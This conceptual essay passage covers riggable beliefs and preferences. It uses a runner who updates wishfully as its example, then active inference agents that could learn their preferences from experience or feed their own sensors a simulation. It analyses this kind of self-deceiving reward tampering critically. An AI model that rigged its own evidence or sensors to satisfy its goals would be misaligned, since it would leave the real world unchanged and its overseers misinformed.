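Suppose the runner cares about *thinking* that she is fast. She gives herself a 40% chance of being fast enough, and a time trial would settle the question. If she updates honestly, her belief after the trial will be 100% with probability 0.4 and 0% with probability 0.6, which averages 40%. She can't expect to feel any better for having run it. If she accepts good news but shrugs off bad news, the average is

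0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 40% = 64%

She has gained 24 percentage points without becoming any faster. Wishful updating lets her use evidence to reward herself, and makes her opinion of her own speed riggable in the same sense as the child's career. If she resists it, she gains nothing even by cheating. When she knows she has slowed the stopwatch down, an honest update on the result leaves her opinion of her speed unchanged.

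This protection is especially important for an agent that stores goals and beliefs in the same form. An active inference agent's preference distribution P* looks like a prediction, but the agent must not learn it from experience as it does its other predictions. Suppose that under P*, 99% of patients are healthy, but the agent keeps seeing 90%. If it updated P* to match, it would come to "prefer" 90% and stop trying to make more patients healthy.

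A defender of the theory can answer that only the deepest preferences, such as those about body temperature, need to stay fixed, while more superficial ones can adapt. This fits how people's plans change, but people are also unsure about their deeper preferences, and nobody can correct a preference that can't change. Fixing the deepest preferences also doesn't stop an agent from satisfying a preference about its observations by feeding its own sensors a simulation.

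Conflicting preferences might offer some protection instead. A runner who wants to feel fast might avoid any race she could lose, but if she also wants her coach's respect, she has a reason to compete. Neither desire is about being fast, yet together they push her to find out whether she is. This works only while the coach is harder to fool than she is, and she may be free to choose a coach who flatters her. A runner who wanted to *be* fast would have no use for flattery, because with an accurate world model she would know that it doesn't make her faster. Similarly, an agent with goals about the outside world and an accurate world model would know that a simulation changes nothing there.
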